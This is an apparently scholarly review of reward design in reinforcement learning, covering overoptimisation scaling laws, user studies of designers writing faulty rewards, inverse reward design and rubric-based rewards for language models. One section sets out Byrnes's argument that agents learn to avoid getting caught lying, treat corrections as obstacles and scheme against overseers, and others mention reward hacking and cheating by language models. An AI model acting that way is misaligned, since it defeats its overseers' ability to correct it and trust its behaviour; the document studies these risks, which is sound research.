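Roughly, α is how fast quality rises at first, and β is how fast the proxy's errors offset that gain. Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, quality peaks when the system picks the highest-scoring of about 1,400 answers, and picking from more makes the chosen answer worse on average.

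This fits the argument from weak learners well. Someone who had optimised only lightly would have seen the proxy score and quality rise together, and could easily have concluded that the grader was sound. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model.

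But the size of the learner made little difference. Gao and colleagues expected a policy with 6 billion parameters to over-optimise sooner than one with 1.2 billion, but quality peaked at almost the same distance for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Their results therefore support the argument if "stronger" means more optimisation, but not if it means a larger model, though they compared only two sizes. Recent results on language models are also mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) found smaller reward-hacking gaps in more capable models, while *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found hacking only above a certain scale in one environment.

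### Byrnes's case for a new field

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI that would learn like the human brain, makes a more radical version of the argument. He accepts that iterative reward design works for now, and calls it "the usual agent debugging loop" in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He expected it to deal with the lying and cheating of language models such as OpenAI's o3, because that behaviour is easy to spot.

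Byrnes thinks the loop will fail once an agent plans well enough to see the programmers' corrections as an obstacle to plan around. Such an agent would behave well as long as the programmers could switch it off. Less competent agents might try to deceive people and get caught, but he expects programmers to train away those warning signs and think they have solved the problem. A designer's experience would then be misleading as well as incomplete, because it would include only cases where the loop worked.

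In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes compares a negative reward for lying with a negative reward for *getting caught* lying. The first sounds sensible and the second terrible, but they are the same reward, since the penalty can only apply when something detects the lie. In his view, setting traps for the agent doesn't solve this. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) gives the example of a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished several times for trying to escape. He has learned which escapes fail, but he still wants to get out, so he won't wait in his cell for the police if a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open.

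Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the agent visibly does and on the state of the world. The CoastRunners score, the nine terms for ANYmal and a suite of software tests are all behaviorist. He thinks human social drives are different because part of the brain's reward system responds to thoughts. People can feel bad just from thinking about a friend's suffering, even if the friend is far away and nobody is watching.

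Byrnes therefore wants a field in which neuroscientists work out how the brain's reward function produces compassion and respect for norms, at least in most people. AI researchers in that field would look for kinds of reward function that hardly anyone has tried, including ones that take the agent's internal workings as an input. He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He doesn't claim to have a solution, and says it would also be good to know if no suitable reward function exists.

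A system for reading thoughts will make mistakes too, and a learner could come to think in ways that it misreads. In *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* (2025), Byrnes gives a partial answer to this problem, which he calls oversimplified. He suggests that the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings only when people are present, and that when they are absent it applies what it has learned without updating it. A person who harms an absent friend therefore doesn't gradually learn to stop minding.

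The whole case depends on a forecast about agents that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning. Byrnes thought in 2025 that language models got most of their ability from imitating human text, which is one reason he was less worried about them. But he expected the same problem in them if reinforcement learning became the main source of their ability.

### Why the expertise might keep up

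Designers gain experience as learners improve, which the argument from weak learners leaves out. They train a somewhat stronger system each time, observe how it behaves, and allow for that in the next one. The environment builders whom Barber and Denain interviewed already work like this, closing one shortcut and then finding out what the model tries instead. Although nobody could have learned to grade a language model by watching a boat, if this practice continues, designers only need experience with each system to prepare them for the next.

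Some of the expertise never depended on a weak learner. Ng and colleagues' theorem concerns the best possible policy, so it becomes more relevant as learners approach it. Knox and colleagues' comparison between crashing and parking also gives the same result however good the driver is. Knowledge that came from tuning, such as a torque weight that happened to work, is more likely to go out of date. Gao and colleagues' experiment suggests that people can learn from light optimisation how heavier optimisation will go wrong. They chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

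In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect rewards to improve during use. They propose rewards based on measured consequences. A fitness assistant's reward, for example, might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and a neural network would adjust the combination in response to the user's feedback. In the thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips, they argue, signs of human concern would change the reward long before the AI got that far. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set each other when they see someone gaming those goals. They acknowledge that this approach does not guarantee perfect alignment.

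Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for steps could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker, and that an agent rewarded for good feedback could force people to give it. He argues that adjusting the combination doesn't help if every available combination has such a flaw. But a user whose tracker was attached to a paint shaker would presumably notice. The disagreement is about whether people will see the failures in time to correct them. The abrupt shifts that Pan and colleagues found are some evidence against relying on gradual correction, though a car parked on a ramp is easy to see, and no agent in their experiment tried to hide its behavior.

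Better models can also make better graders. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning the reward from users' feedback, separately from training the policy to maximise it, so developers can improve the grader as well as the agent. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, larger reward models were harder to over-optimise, and more training data helped too. Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of retraining the grader on fresh judgements as the policy changes. Under some simplifying assumptions, dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into k equal stages, each with a new grader, adds βd log k to the final gold score. With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, this raises the score from about 3.1 with one grader to 7.3 with four.

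Paul Christiano, whom Byrnes quotes, is most optimistic about a reward function "that gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained". Byrnes grants that such a grader might stop an agent of similar ability from drifting very far into deception. But he argues that it would miss some cases, so the agent would still learn to avoid getting caught. He adds that the models doing the grading might have the same problem. Gao and colleagues' models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and they warn that their formulas may break down for models that can.

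The most hopeful possibility is that stronger systems will need less exact rewards. Somebody asked to win a boat race doesn't need a rule against circling in a lagoon. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on a method that gives a machine something like this understanding, by having it treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and work out when to trust it. A boat trained this way might infer that its designer had ordinary racing in mind, and that the score is poor evidence about what to do in the lagoon. With this approach, a system that inferred intentions better would make the designer's job easier.

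Language models learn a great deal about human intentions from text, but ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't make them act on it. If an answer that the user would reject gets a high score, training makes such answers more likely, even if the model could have predicted the rejection. Inverse reward design avoids this by making the inferred intention the system's goal. Without a method like this, a better understanding of the designer could also help a model predict which shortcuts the designer will miss.

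## Do experienced designers write correct rewards?

Trying to pass on expertise in reward design makes sense only if experienced designers have it. The craft view assumes they do, and *Eureka* uses their rewards as the baseline in its comparisons. Booth and colleagues tested this assumption on a task small enough that they could calculate whether each reward was correct, and most participants wrote an incorrect one.

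### What practitioners say they do

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from the AI research divisions of two large companies and from two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward within the past year. Nearly all (92%) had used trial and error. Fifteen had started from a reward somebody else had written, fifteen from intuition about how the agent would learn, and only ten by specifying a performance objective. These counts overlap because respondents could choose several answers.

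To judge a reward, 18 designers watched the trained agent and 15 plotted a performance metric. Only two scored example trajectories, which is close to the on-paper comparison that Knox considers the most powerful check. Seven had caught their agent exploiting a loophole, and 13 had changed the reward because learning had stalled. Three years later, *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still describes trial and error as common among experts.

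### A reward made of four numbers

A survey can't measure how good the resulting rewards were, so Booth and colleagues used a version of Singh and colleagues' grid with food in one corner and water in another. (Other researchers have since tested design tools on it, as in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025).) As before, the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and the task metric is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. An episode lasts 200 steps.

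A reward consists of four numbers, written [a, b, c, d]:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The metric itself is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1, discarded rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water, and kept 5,196. They wanted to know how often a reward is *overfitted*, meaning that it suits one learning set-up but not others. In their definition, r₁ is overfitted to a set-up D₁ if some other reward r₂ satisfies both

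M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) and M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

where M is the average task metric and D is a wider range of set-ups. A set-up includes the learning algorithm and its settings.

They trained agents under all 5,196 rewards with Q-learning, an algorithm that stores its estimates in a table, and varied the discount factor and the learning rate (how far each experience shifts an estimate). They also trained agents under 107 rewards with Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN. Each time, they ranked the rewards by how much the agents ate over all of training. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs of rewards that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

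| What changed | τ |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A τ of 0.04 means the two rankings agree on about 52% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. So knowing which rewards worked well with one discount factor barely helps predict which will work well with another.

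Some of this is probably noise, since each ranking is based on ten training runs per reward. Booth and colleagues therefore retrained the most extreme cases. Across 1,000 runs, the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] gave the agent about 94,000 fed steps with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] originally gave 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Across 30 new runs, it gave about 139,000 and 15,000, a smaller but still large gap.

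The results are less discouraging for anyone who wants one reward that works across settings. The best reward for a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. In the retraining, it also matched the best reward for 0.5 and beat the best one for 0.8, though it did less well with a higher learning rate. It gives a fed step 0.55 more than a hungry one, regardless of thirst, so it is the task metric on a different scale. With PPO and A2C, the best reward was exactly the task metric. These results support the textbook rule of rewarding outcomes. In Singh and colleagues' version, rewards that gave credit for drinking did better, but their agent had 75,000 steps to learn, and this one had 400,000.

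### Thirty designers, one hour each

Booth and colleagues then gave the task to 30 people from four American research universities. Participants had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They could watch the agent, plot its return and the task metric, and see a map of where it spent its time. They talked aloud as they worked. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 struggled with a grid of 36 squares, so the researchers cut the grid to 16 squares for the other 18.

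Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Nearly all (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain metric. Shaping is usually necessary in practice, so they may have learned the habit from experience.

To check a reward, Booth and colleagues computed a near-perfect policy for it and measured how much the agent ate. If the agent ate as much as under the plain metric, the reward was valid for that placement of food and water. When food and water were in adjacent corners and close together, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) were valid. When they were as far apart as possible, only 14 (47%) were valid, and the other 16 participants had written rewards that failed to encode the task.

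Eleven of those 16 rewards worked in the easiest layout. The program placed the food and water at random for each new agent, so a designer who trained four agents and watched them might never have seen the layout in which their reward failed.

### Why the best policy is to keep drinking

One participant, P25, submitted the rewards [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1, and being both is worst, so it gets −1. P25 also thought it better to be only hungry (0.3) than only thirsty (−0.35). That ranking is sensible, because an agent that isn't thirsty can go and eat, while a thirsty one has to find water first.

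An agent that stands at the water and drinks at every step is always hungry and never thirsty. It earns 0.3 points a step, or 60 points in an episode, without eating anything.

Now suppose the food is in the opposite corner of the small grid, six moves away. Thirst returns after ten steps on average, so a typical trip looks like this:

- six steps to the food, hungry but not thirsty, at 0.3 each: 1.8
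- four steps of eating, at 1.0 each: 4.0
- six steps back to the water, hungry and thirsty, at −1.0 each: −6.0

A typical trip earns −0.2 over 16 steps, while drinking for 16 steps earns 4.8. The time before thirst returns varies, but averaged over all the possibilities, trips earn about 0.06 points a step, still far below 0.3, so the best policy is to stay at the water. Lowering the 0.3 to 0 wouldn't help, because the penalty for thirst also keeps the agent from leaving. The typical trip would then earn −2, and drinking would earn 0.

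If the food is only three moves away, the two policies earn almost the same reward, about 0.3 points a step. So to tell whether this reward works, a designer needs to know how far the agent has to walk as well as the four numbers.

Booth and colleagues call the underlying error weighing *state goodness*. The designer scores each state by how good it is to be in. The learning algorithm adds these scores up over the whole episode, so a mediocre state that the agent can occupy forever may yield more total reward than an excellent one that takes effort to reach. In the transcripts, 83% of participants reasoned about state goodness, but only 30% mentioned that reward accumulates or that the agent may visit some states more often than others. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. They note that non-experts make the same mistake when they train an agent with live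 feedback.

This way of thinking doesn't always lead to a bad reward. Since 25 participants reasoned about state goodness and 14 wrote valid rewards, at least nine did both. P25's four numbers would have been useful as the potential Φ in Ng and colleagues' theorem, which resembles a judgement of how promising a state is. If P25 had kept the plain metric as the reward and used the numbers as Φ, with Φ set to 0 at the end of the episode, the best policy would have stayed the same.

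Knowing that reward accumulates isn't always enough either. Another participant, P23, said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23's reward was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives 0.5 for that state. With food and water in opposite corners, the typical trip scores 6.7 points and drinking scores 8, so a short calculation would have exposed the fault. P23 may have thought of the principle too late to use it.

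### Did the designers overfit?

Booth and colleagues also checked whether participants had overfitted their rewards. They used standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C to retrain agents on all the rewards from the 22 people who had tried several and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layout. For 15 of the 22 (68%), at least one algorithm did much better with a reward that the participant had tried and rejected.

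For example, P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. With DDQN, the rejected reward led to about 138,000 fed steps and the submitted one to about 1,000. Divided by 100, the submitted reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is similar to the rejected one. Multiplying a reward by 100 doesn't change the best policy, but it can severely disrupt the training of a neural network whose settings suit small rewards.

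The 68% figure is less bad than it sounds. If a designer tries four rewards and the three algorithms rank them in unrelated orders, the submitted reward has only a 1 in 64 chance of ranking first with all three. A designer could therefore fail this test without tailoring the reward to one algorithm, although the test is more lenient than this example because it ignores small differences. When Booth and colleagues instead compared averages across the three algorithms, 46% of participants had overfitted.

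Overfitting also may not matter to a designer who only needs one robot to walk using one algorithm, but it makes what the designer learned much harder to pass on. If the weights are right only for one algorithm with one learning rate, neither a table of them nor the designer's feel for which ones work is much use to anyone with a different set-up. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to state the task and one to help the algorithm learn, much as Knox does.

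### What one hour can show

This doesn't show that expertise in reward design is an illusion, because few of the 30 participants can have had the years of practice that expertise requires on the craft view. They counted as experts if they had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth. One was a postdoctoral researcher, 17 were PhD students, five were master's students and seven were undergraduates. Booth and colleagues report the results for all 30 together, so their paper doesn't show whether the more experienced participants did better.

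The conditions were also unlike real work. *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment* (Booth, 2024) stresses that experts made these errors "even in a trivial setting", and the simplicity does make the errors more striking. But a toy grid also removes much of what experienced designers rely on, such as familiarity with a particular robot and weeks of watching it fail. Participants' bonuses depended on how much a real agent ate during training, while the validity check was based on what a nearly perfect learner would do. A reward can fail the check and still train a decent agent, at least if the agent never discovers that it could stay at the water.

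There is some evidence that longer experience doesn't prevent this kind of error. The driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined came from published research, whose designers had far more than an hour, yet seven of nine gave a crash a higher return than staying parked. These designers also failed to add up the reward over a whole episode. Trial and error may be a poor way to learn to avoid this mistake, because a designer who is satisfied with the agent's behavior has no reason to add up the reward.

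### Novices and experts on the same tasks

*Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to comparing levels of experience. Its 51 designers were 48 computer science students who had learned about reinforcement learning in class but had hardly used it, and three programmers with master's-level training and practical experience of it. Thirty-two of the students had 45 minutes to write a shaping reward, half for the game Pursuit and half for Super Mario.

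In Pursuit, two predators chase a prey around a grid of 400 squares. Fifteen of the 16 students wrote a reward that helped. During training, their predators took 45 turns on average to catch the prey, compared with 144 without shaping. Fourteen of the 16 rewarded moves towards the prey and discouraged all others. Writing a helpful reward doesn't seem to take much skill when such an obvious idea works.

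In Mario, 11 of the 16 shaping rewards were flawed, in that the agent did worse with them than without any shaping. Mario has to avoid enemies and gaps and collect coins as well as move right, towards the princess, which is the obvious thing to reward. Rosenfeld and colleagues blame the flawed rewards on the 45-minute time limit. Each test took up to half a minute instead of a few seconds, so testing used up much of that time.

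The three experts had one task each and no time limit, and all of their agents beat the unaided learner. The Mario expert's reward favoured moving right and staying clear of enemies and obstacles. He wrote it in about two hours, after spending two and a half hours on another method for the same game, and said the earlier work had made the reward easier to write. His success may therefore owe as much to time spent with Mario as to his years of programming. The study can't separate these two effects because it had only one expert per task, and the experts worked under different conditions from the students.

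Two of the experts also said that their best reward was one of their first. The Pursuit expert tried about a dozen and found none better than the first, and the Mario expert felt that his rewards got worse the longer he worked on them. Two people are not much evidence, but their accounts don't fit the idea that designers reach a good reward by gradual refinement. Experience may help designers make a good first guess.

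One detail of the Pursuit expert's reward does look like real expertise. He used the students' idea, but his bonuses and penalties were only 10⁻²², while catching the prey pays 1. An untrained agent has no reason to prefer one move to another, so even a tiny bonus can presumably break the tie and send it the right way. But the agent could collect such bonuses for billions of steps without their ever rivalling a catch, so the shaping can't distract it from the task. An expert can explain this trick to a beginner in two sentences. (It would probably not work with a neural network, where such a small number would vanish among the approximation errors.)

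### People who have never trained an agent

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested people recruited online, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. Fifteen of them watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they had to specify the behaviour once as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and once as a reward, by giving points for certain actions when certain facts were true.

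The researchers expected goals to be easier, but only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards. People often listed facts that were true only halfway through, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which made the goal impossible to reach. In a reward, giving points for picking up the suitcase does no harm. Rewards lost their advantage in two follow-up studies. In the first, which had only five participants, the videos highlighted which facts had stopped being true, and 73% of goals and 67% of rewards were correct. In the second, 15 other people gave points for facts alone, and both figures were 67%. In a separate test, 15 people saw a goal or a reward and had to pick the matching behaviour from three videos. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards.

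The tasks were too different for the 47% here and the 47% of valid rewards in the Hungry Thirsty study to show that training in reinforcement learning makes no difference. Rani and colleagues used small worlds without chance events, in which the agent couldn't get stuck in a loop, so participants could award points for whatever seemed good without the agent collecting them forever. Booth and colleagues' participants mostly thought about rewards in the same way, despite their training, but the agent in that study could stay at the water and keep drinking.

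## Does written guidance help the people and models that use it?

Most of Booth and colleagues' participants scored each state by how good it was to be in and overlooked that rewards add up. A researcher could test whether a one-paragraph warning about this helps by giving it to half of a group of designers, asking everyone to write a reward for the same task, and comparing the results. The same experiment could test Knox and colleagues' eight sanity checks. They didn't run it, and no controlled test of a reward-design checklist has turned up elsewhere, although one may exist.

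Researchers have tested other aids, mainly software tools, working procedures and written criteria for grading language models. Some aids transfer expertise, so the user learns something an expert knows, such as that rewards accumulate. Others draw out preferences the user already has, such as that a parked car is better than a crashed one, and put them into the reward. An aid that only draws out preferences can produce a good reward without making its user better at designing the next one.

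### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

Calarina Muslimani and colleagues, in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several attempts at a task, or gambles between attempts, from best to worst. The reward function ranks the same items by their returns. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties:

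σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. A coefficient of 1 means the rankings fully agree, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Knox's example of a reward that favours reckless driving has four items to rank: a safe trip (10), a car that crashes on one trip in ten (4 on average), a parked car (0) and a crash (−50). The reward ranks the risky car above the parked one, but most people would rank the parked car higher. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the designer makes the crash penalty larger than 90, the risky car's average falls below 0 and the coefficient rises to 1.

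The coefficient doesn't distinguish serious disagreements from minor ones. Suppose another reward gives −1 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. It too ranks only one pair differently from the person and gets 0.67, but the best policy under it is never to leave the parking space. A designer therefore needs to look at which pairs the reward and the person rank differently.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners who had all done reinforcement learning research, using the small grid task with food and water. Participants saw a ranking of 12 recorded attempts. They believed a domain expert had ranked them, but the researchers had derived the ranking from the task metric. Participants then chose between two rewards at a time, each either written by a participant in Booth and colleagues' study or rescaled from one of those. A choice counted as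 correct if agents trained under the chosen reward did better on the task metric.

When participants saw only the rewards and the ranking, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than guessing. When they also saw each reward's coefficient, they chose correctly 93% of the time. A plot of where the rankings differed raised this only to 95%. Participants took about half as long with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant. The measured times also exclude the time needed to produce the ranking.

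The gain in accuracy is large but not very surprising, because the ranking and the correct answers came from the same metric, so a participant could do well just by picking the higher number. Nearly all participants (91%) said that the coefficient, with or without the plot, improved their understanding of the rewards. But the researchers did not test whether participants had become better at judging rewards without it. Participants also did not have to write a reward, which Muslimani and colleagues leave to future work. The coefficient helps designers use somebody else's preferences, but there is no evidence yet that it teaches them to judge or write rewards themselves.

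### The written reward as a clue

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, leave the designer alone and change what the robot does with the reward. Theirs is the method behind *Active Inverse Reward Design*, in which the robot treats the written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants. The central assumption is that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind. In symbols,

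P(r̃ | r*) ∝ exp(β · J*(r̃))

Here r̃ is the written reward and r* is the true one. J*(r̃) is the true reward that a robot collects in the training environment if it follows r̃, and β measures how good the designer is assumed to be. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one.

For example, a designer wants a robot to cross a field quickly and writes a reward of −1 per square. The test field contains only grass and dirt. In use, the robot can take a four-square route that includes one square of lava or an eight-square detour around it. The short route earns −4 and the detour earns −8, so a robot that maximizes the reward as written crosses the lava.

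Adding −10 or +10 for lava to the reward would have produced the same behaviour in the test field, so the written reward is no evidence about which the designer would want. If the extra amount is −10, 0 or +10, the short route is worth −14, −4 or 6, while the detour is always worth −8. A robot that prepares for the worst case takes the detour, but one that goes by the average still crosses the lava, because the short route averages −4. To avoid the lava, the robot therefore needs to be cautious as well as uncertain about the reward. The drawback, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

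In simulations, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward function literally. This held even when the designer had not defined lava as a category and the robot had only raw measurements of each square. The designers were simulated too, so the experiments don't show how well the assumption fits real people.

Booth and colleagues' results suggest that inverse reward design would suit some of the faulty rewards. Most of the rewards that failed when food and water were far apart still worked in the easiest layout, and inverse reward design suits these if the robot knows which layouts the designer had considered. The rest failed even in the easiest layout, so a robot that took them as evidence of good behaviour there would draw the wrong conclusions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that designers' errors are random, but mistaking a good state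 for a good reward is a systematic error.

### One scene at a time

The same inference can make a designer's job easier. Designers often find that a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment. A program then combines these rewards, treating each as evidence about one true reward.

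They tested this on people recruited online. Thirty participants used sliders to set a reward for moving across a grid with different kinds of terrain, and 60 did so for a robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. Everyone tried both methods, working on each environment separately and on all of them together. On average, the separate method took 51.4% less time. In new environments, the resulting rewards also led to 69.8% less *regret*, the true reward a robot loses by not behaving ideally.

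Of these studies, this one comes closest to a controlled test of a design procedure, and its controls are fairly good. In the grid experiment, participants always used the separate method first, so practice would have favoured the other method. Ratner and colleagues also applied their inference to the rewards people had designed for all environments together, and the separate method still did better. It helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain, and the methods performed about the same when each contained two or all five.

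But the researchers showed participants the desired path and asked only for weights that would produce it. Real designers also have to decide what good behaviour is and notice when they have forgotten something. The instruction to work on one environment at a time is easy to pass on and may be the only advice in this literature shown to help novices, but it still depends on the program that combines the rewards.

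He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, address situations the designer hasn't thought of. The designer writes a reward for a few traffic scenes, and their program works out which true rewards would be consistent with it. It then searches for a new scene where the designer's next reward would narrow the possibilities the most. The designer watches what the car does there, revises the reward, and gets another scene.

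Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's own institution designed rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. They did four rounds with scenes from the tool, four with scenes chosen at random and four with the most crowded scenes. The researchers then counted seven kinds of violation in new scenes, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping. Rewards designed with the tool's scenes led to the fewest violations on average.

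The useful scenes often didn't look difficult. In one, the road was almost empty, but the positions of two other cars led the automated car to crash. Crowded scenes tended to repeat problems the designer had already fixed. In some of the tool's scenes, the car narrowly avoided a collision. This broke none of the seven rules, but the experts rated it as bad driving.

Unlike Knox and colleagues' checks, this tool generates new test cases. It automates part of an experienced designer's search for problems, but the expert still judges what the car did. The study doesn't show whether the tool works better than experts who pick their own test scenes, because a program picked the scenes in every condition. The tool also needs a simulator, a large supply of realistic scenes and a list of features that might matter.

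### A procedure for people who are not experts

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Di Yang Shi and Knox, August 2026) presents a three-step framework for people without training in reinforcement learning.

In the first step, the designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters until they reach a fundamental objective. For a car journey, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction are both ways to save time. The designer then chooses a measure for each fundamental objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds.

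The second step removes redundant measurements. The designer draws a diagram of which quantities cause which others. A quantity can be left out if the reward already covers all its causes. Suppose passengers' discomfort depends only on jerky driving and cabin noise. A designer who measures both doesn't need a passenger survey, but one who measures only jerkiness does. If the designer knows what each measurement costs, a standard algorithm finds the cheapest set that covers everything.

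In the third step, the designer sets the weights by answering "would you rather" questions. Suppose a minute saved is worth between nothing and $4. The first question might be whether you would pay $20 to save ten minutes. If you wouldn't, a minute is worth less than $2 to you, and the next question is whether you would pay $10. Each answer halves the range, so after five questions it is 12.5 cents wide. With more terms the geometry is harder, but the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

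The second and third steps are precise enough for a program to carry out, but the first still relies on judgement, which can go wrong. For example, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk as a measure of collision avoidance, but an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian raises both. The second step can also replace an outcome with its causes, so that the reward again targets means rather than outcomes. The third step assumes reliable answers. If you answer one question wrongly, the procedure discards the half of the range that contains the right value, and no later answer can contradict the mistake.

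Shi and Knox report no user study or other experiment, so nobody knows yet whether non-experts can follow the procedure or whether it improves their rewards. The first step is meant to teach them to keep asking what an objective is for, as expert designers do. The third step draws out preferences.

A related system gives some evidence about these two parts, though from language models instead of people. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), one language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator, and the two agree on a few measurable features. The system then generates pairs of outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more under lighter rules, collects judgments of which is better, and fits weights to those judgments.

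They tested it on Pan and colleagues' pandemic, insulin and traffic simulations, with two different true rewards for each, and scored the results by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient over 500 real trajectories. For comparison, they asked a language model to write the reward directly, sometimes with a description of the objectives. The description was either one that a careful stakeholder might write or a more detailed one written by a model that had seen the true reward's code.

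For an insulin reward that put health risks first, the version a model wrote directly scored 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic description and 0.21 with the detailed one, differences well within the noise of three runs. When a model instead used the realistic description to answer the comparison questions, the reward fitted to its answers scored 0.85. The realistic description therefore contained enough information, but the model that wrote the reward directly failed to turn it into suitable weights.

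Descriptions did help in other cases. For an insulin reward that put cost and the risk of death first, the realistic description raised the score for writing the reward directly from at most 0.2 to 0.79. Answering comparisons scored slightly higher, at 0.89. Comparisons usually did best across the three simulations, but they did worse than direct writing for one of the traffic rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had no human participants, and they leave open whether people can reason sensibly about imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible.

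### How a rubric becomes a reward

Written guidance can serve as a language model's reward when a second model (the judge) grades each answer against a rubric. Developers use rubrics mainly for tasks without a single correct answer that a program could check, but rubrics can also supplement a program's check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise bad reasoning steps which a check of the final answer would miss.

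Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a separate rubric for each question. The simplest way to turn it into a number is a weighted average:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

where c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight of that criterion. One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood. The standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous.

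The table applies the rubric to two invented answers, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training. Answer A does the calculation and recommends the full 780 at once. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
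| Shows the steps to 780 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Notes that the acidosis calls for caution | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions the danger of overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.45** | **0.49** |

The dangerous answer scores almost as well as the safe one. Each criterion is sensible, but the weights let good arithmetic nearly make up for a harmful dose. Knox's method of comparing two outcomes would quickly reveal this. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10, which leaves the weighting of a dangerous dose to the judge. This worked better than the weighted average in their experiments, although it is harder to see how the judge arrives at its score.

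### Who writes the rubric, and what it adds

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small language model with rewards from several sources and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations for which doctors have written grading criteria.

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a rubric by a language model | 32.0% |
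| Judge with a rubric by doctors | 34.8% |
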